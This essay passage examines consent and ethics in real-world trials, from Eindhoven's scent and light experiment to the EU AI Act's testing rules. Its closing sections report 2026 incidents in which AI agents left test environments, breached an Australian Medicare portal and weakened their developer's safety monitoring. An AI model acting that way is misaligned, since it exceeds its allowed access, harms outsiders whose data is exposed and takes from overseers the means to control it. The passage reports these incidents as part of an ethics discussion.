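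A programme manager interviewed for Leiden-Delft-Erasmus Universities' *Residents happily participate if the data is useful to them* defends the use of scent and light in Eindhoven. On this view, a government may influence people without their noticing if it serves a public interest and the alternative would be more intrusive. Many people would accept that to prevent violence, since the alternative may be more police officers with batons. It is harder to accept as a way to sell more beer. The project had both aims, so somebody should have asked the public which of them it supported.

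### Telling everyone

The political scientists Rose McDermott and Peter Hatemi think researchers give up on consent too easily. In an essay summarised in Brown University's *Field research has changed, and so should ethical guidelines, Brown professor says* (2020), they argue that the rules of research ethics predate experiments on huge numbers of people. They say field experiments have changed election outcomes and stoked racial resentment, and want universities, journals and professional associations to set and enforce new standards. They also propose a principle of "respect for wider communities" to protect people far outside the group that researchers meant to study (quoted in Watson Institute, *Ethics in Field Experimentation*, 2020).

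Mollen quotes an argument about consent: "If one can manipulate millions, then one can consent millions." Governments already warn whole populations about fires and closed roads by radio, billboard and phone alert, so researchers could announce an experiment the same way.

This answer fits what people say they want. Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, asked 499 American social media users what determines their concern over such research. Of nine factors, respondents most often rated participants' awareness of the study as extremely important (38.3 percent, compared with 21.2 percent for the type of data and 11.2 percent for how long researchers collected it). They also found four real experiments somewhat acceptable on the whole. However, they were answering an online survey, and people who discover that they have been in an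 experiment may react differently.

Notice is still less than consent. Someone who reads a sign at the end of the Stratumseind can take another street, but someone who works there or is meeting friends there has less choice. Pedestrians in Tempe could not have avoided every road that Uber used. People also fail to notice much of the data collection around them. In a study described in NL Times' *Dutch have no idea how much they're watched in cities* (2019), more than 1,500 people searched a virtual city for 20 data collection points, such as a radio mast or an officer's body camera. Most found 10, even though they were looking. An online register listed the cameras on the Stratumseind, but a visitor would have had to know that the register existed.

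Telling people about a trial can also change its result. People who have read that orange lamps will calm them may feel calmer for that reason, or may misbehave to prove the city wrong. This is a problem if the trial is meant to isolate the effect of the lamps, but mostly an advantage if it is meant to show what people value, because people can hardly form an opinion about a test they have not heard of. Kanters took the silence about the Eindhoven trial for a lack of interest, but it may only have meant that few people knew about it.

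Organisers can also find out what a crowd thinks without identifying everyone in it. The city could have explained the trial to a random sample of 400 visitors as they left and asked whether they objected, and why. If all of them had answered, the result would have been accurate to within about 5 percentage points. The city would then have known roughly how many visitors objected and their reasons, although this would not have protected them.

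### New rules for research in open settings

Mollen doubts that anyone can extend the old rules far enough. Researchers can avoid the identification problem by controlling the setting more tightly, for instance by closing the Stratumseind for an evening and admitting only people who have signed up. But then they test the lamps on volunteers at an organised event, and the results may not apply to an ordinary Saturday. Mollen therefore calls for a research ethics designed for open settings, in which the identification problem is one of the first things to address.

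Mollen also wants the same rules for companies and cities as for universities. At present, partners in a joint project can get around the stricter university rules by having the company collect the data, so that the university only analyses existing data. He examines four possible reasons for treating companies more leniently: their research is less risky, takes place in a different setting, has different aims or belongs to a different profession. He rejects the first three fairly easily and admits that his answer to the last is inconclusive.

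Mollen calls for new rules but does not set them out, and he concedes there is little evidence that ethical regulation makes research safer. Still, the consistency he asks for would have helped in Eindhoven, where Kanters himself wanted an ethics committee like those in medicine.

In *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media*, Straub and Burton (2025) observe that earlier calls for new guidelines produced none that lasted. They propose that researchers, platforms and users govern experiments together. This suits a platform, which can contact its users and invite some to take part. The organisers of an experiment on a street would have to recruit people on the spot, because there is no list of the people who use it.

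### The EU's rules for testing AI on the public

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these duties into law. As adopted in 2024, it exempts research and development on an AI system before the system goes on the market or into use, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in hiring, education and policing, the Act offers two ways to run such tests.

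The first is a regulatory sandbox, which Article 57 describes as a controlled environment where a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a public authority's supervision. The authority helps the company identify risks, especially to fundamental rights, health and safety, and can suspend the testing if nobody can reduce a serious risk. A company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to others. If the test involves the public, the authority agrees the safeguards with the "participants", which in this part of the Act means the companies and not the people on whom they test their systems.

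Article 60 allows companies to test many high-risk systems outside a sandbox, on conditions such as these:

- The company submits a plan to the national authority, which must approve it. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, this counts as approval, unless national law says otherwise.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The company can extend it by up to six more if it explains why.
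- People who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability receive appropriate protection.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.
- The subjects give informed consent, and can withdraw at any time without a reason and have their data deleted.

Article 61 requires the company to give people certain information before they consent, including the purpose of the test, how long it will last and how to have a decision reversed. Each person receives a copy of their consent. Mollen approves of the incentive this creates, since companies must meet the conditions to bring a system to market. He also notes that the conditions demand a lot of the authorities and leave terms such as protection for vulnerable groups vague.

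The consent rule works well for a hospital or an employer with a list of names. The Act makes an exception for policing when asking for consent would prevent the test. The test can then go ahead without consent, as long as neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the subjects and their data are deleted afterwards. This raises the identification problem again, because an authority can hardly check that a test had no negative effect on unidentified people. The Act also defines a subject as someone who participates in the test, which leaves it unclear whether a passer-by counts as a subject.

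The Eindhoven system might not count as high-risk. If it infers stress from people's voices, it could qualify as emotion recognition, which the Act lists as high-risk. But if it only counts people and detects breaking glass, it probably would not be high-risk, and Article 60 would not protect the crowd.

The Act required each member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many duties for high-risk systems, so some rules may apply later than the dates in the 2024 text.

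The Act also provides ways to record what people learn. After a sandbox project, the authority writes an exit report on the project's results and "learning outcomes", but the public can read it only if both the company and the authority agree. Authorities must also publish at least a summary of their annual reports, the first of which is due a year after a sandbox opens. Spain started early with a pilot for 12 systems, which produced guides on how companies can comply with the Act. The guides offer useful knowledge about organisation, but they take for granted the values that the Act already protects. An exit report could describe how the people affected came to see privacy or fairness differently, but Article 57 does not require anyone to ask them.

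### Agents that reached outside systems

The Eindhoven lamps directly affected only people on the street where the test took place. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) affected organisations that had nothing to do with the developer's work.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, so the public learned of them months later. Anthropic has also disclosed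 that agents got out of test environments and into other systems.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 20 October OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation.

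By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Act's wording partly supports them, because it describes real-world testing as deliberate testing outside a laboratory to gather data, and an agent that gets out of a closed test does not fit that description. However, the Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, expressly including those that arise during development.

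### What escapes mean for small, reversible trials

Mollen quotes the sociologists Gross and Krohn, who argue that laboratories are useful because mistakes there stay in "a special world" and people can soon forget their consequences. A small trial outside the laboratory keeps some of that advantage. The number of users is a fair measure of how many people a mistake can harm when the trial is of a cleaning product or a street lamp, but not when it is of an AI agent. An agent with no users outside the company can still reach the records of people on another continent, so its developer has to judge the size of a trial by what the agent could gain access to.

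Reversing the technical change is again not enough. OpenAI can halt a job and go back to an earlier model, but nobody can undo the exposure of an outsider's data, and a government that has lost confidence in a portal may have to check or rebuild it. Bergen makes the stricter demand that people be able to undo the consequences of an experiment, which would rule out giving a poorly understood agent any route to important systems.

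The difficulty of identifying everyone affected does not excuse a long delay in telling them. OpenAI could not have named every Australian with a stake in the portal. But once it knew which portal its agent had entered, it knew which government to tell, and that government could more easily find and inform its citizens.

Stricter containment limits what developers can learn about human values. Tests in a sealed environment can show whether a model tries to get out, but not how people feel about an agent that reads their email or argues with their insurer. Finding that out requires real people and real services. Developers could limit such trials to users who have signed up and outside systems whose owners have agreed. This would restore consent in a practical form, since the owner of a computer system is far easier to identify than the people in a crowd. The users' correspondents would still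 be in the trial without having been asked, so developers would have to give them notice and a way to object. Developers would also have to agree beforehand with system owners on how soon to tell them if an agent goes somewhere it should not.
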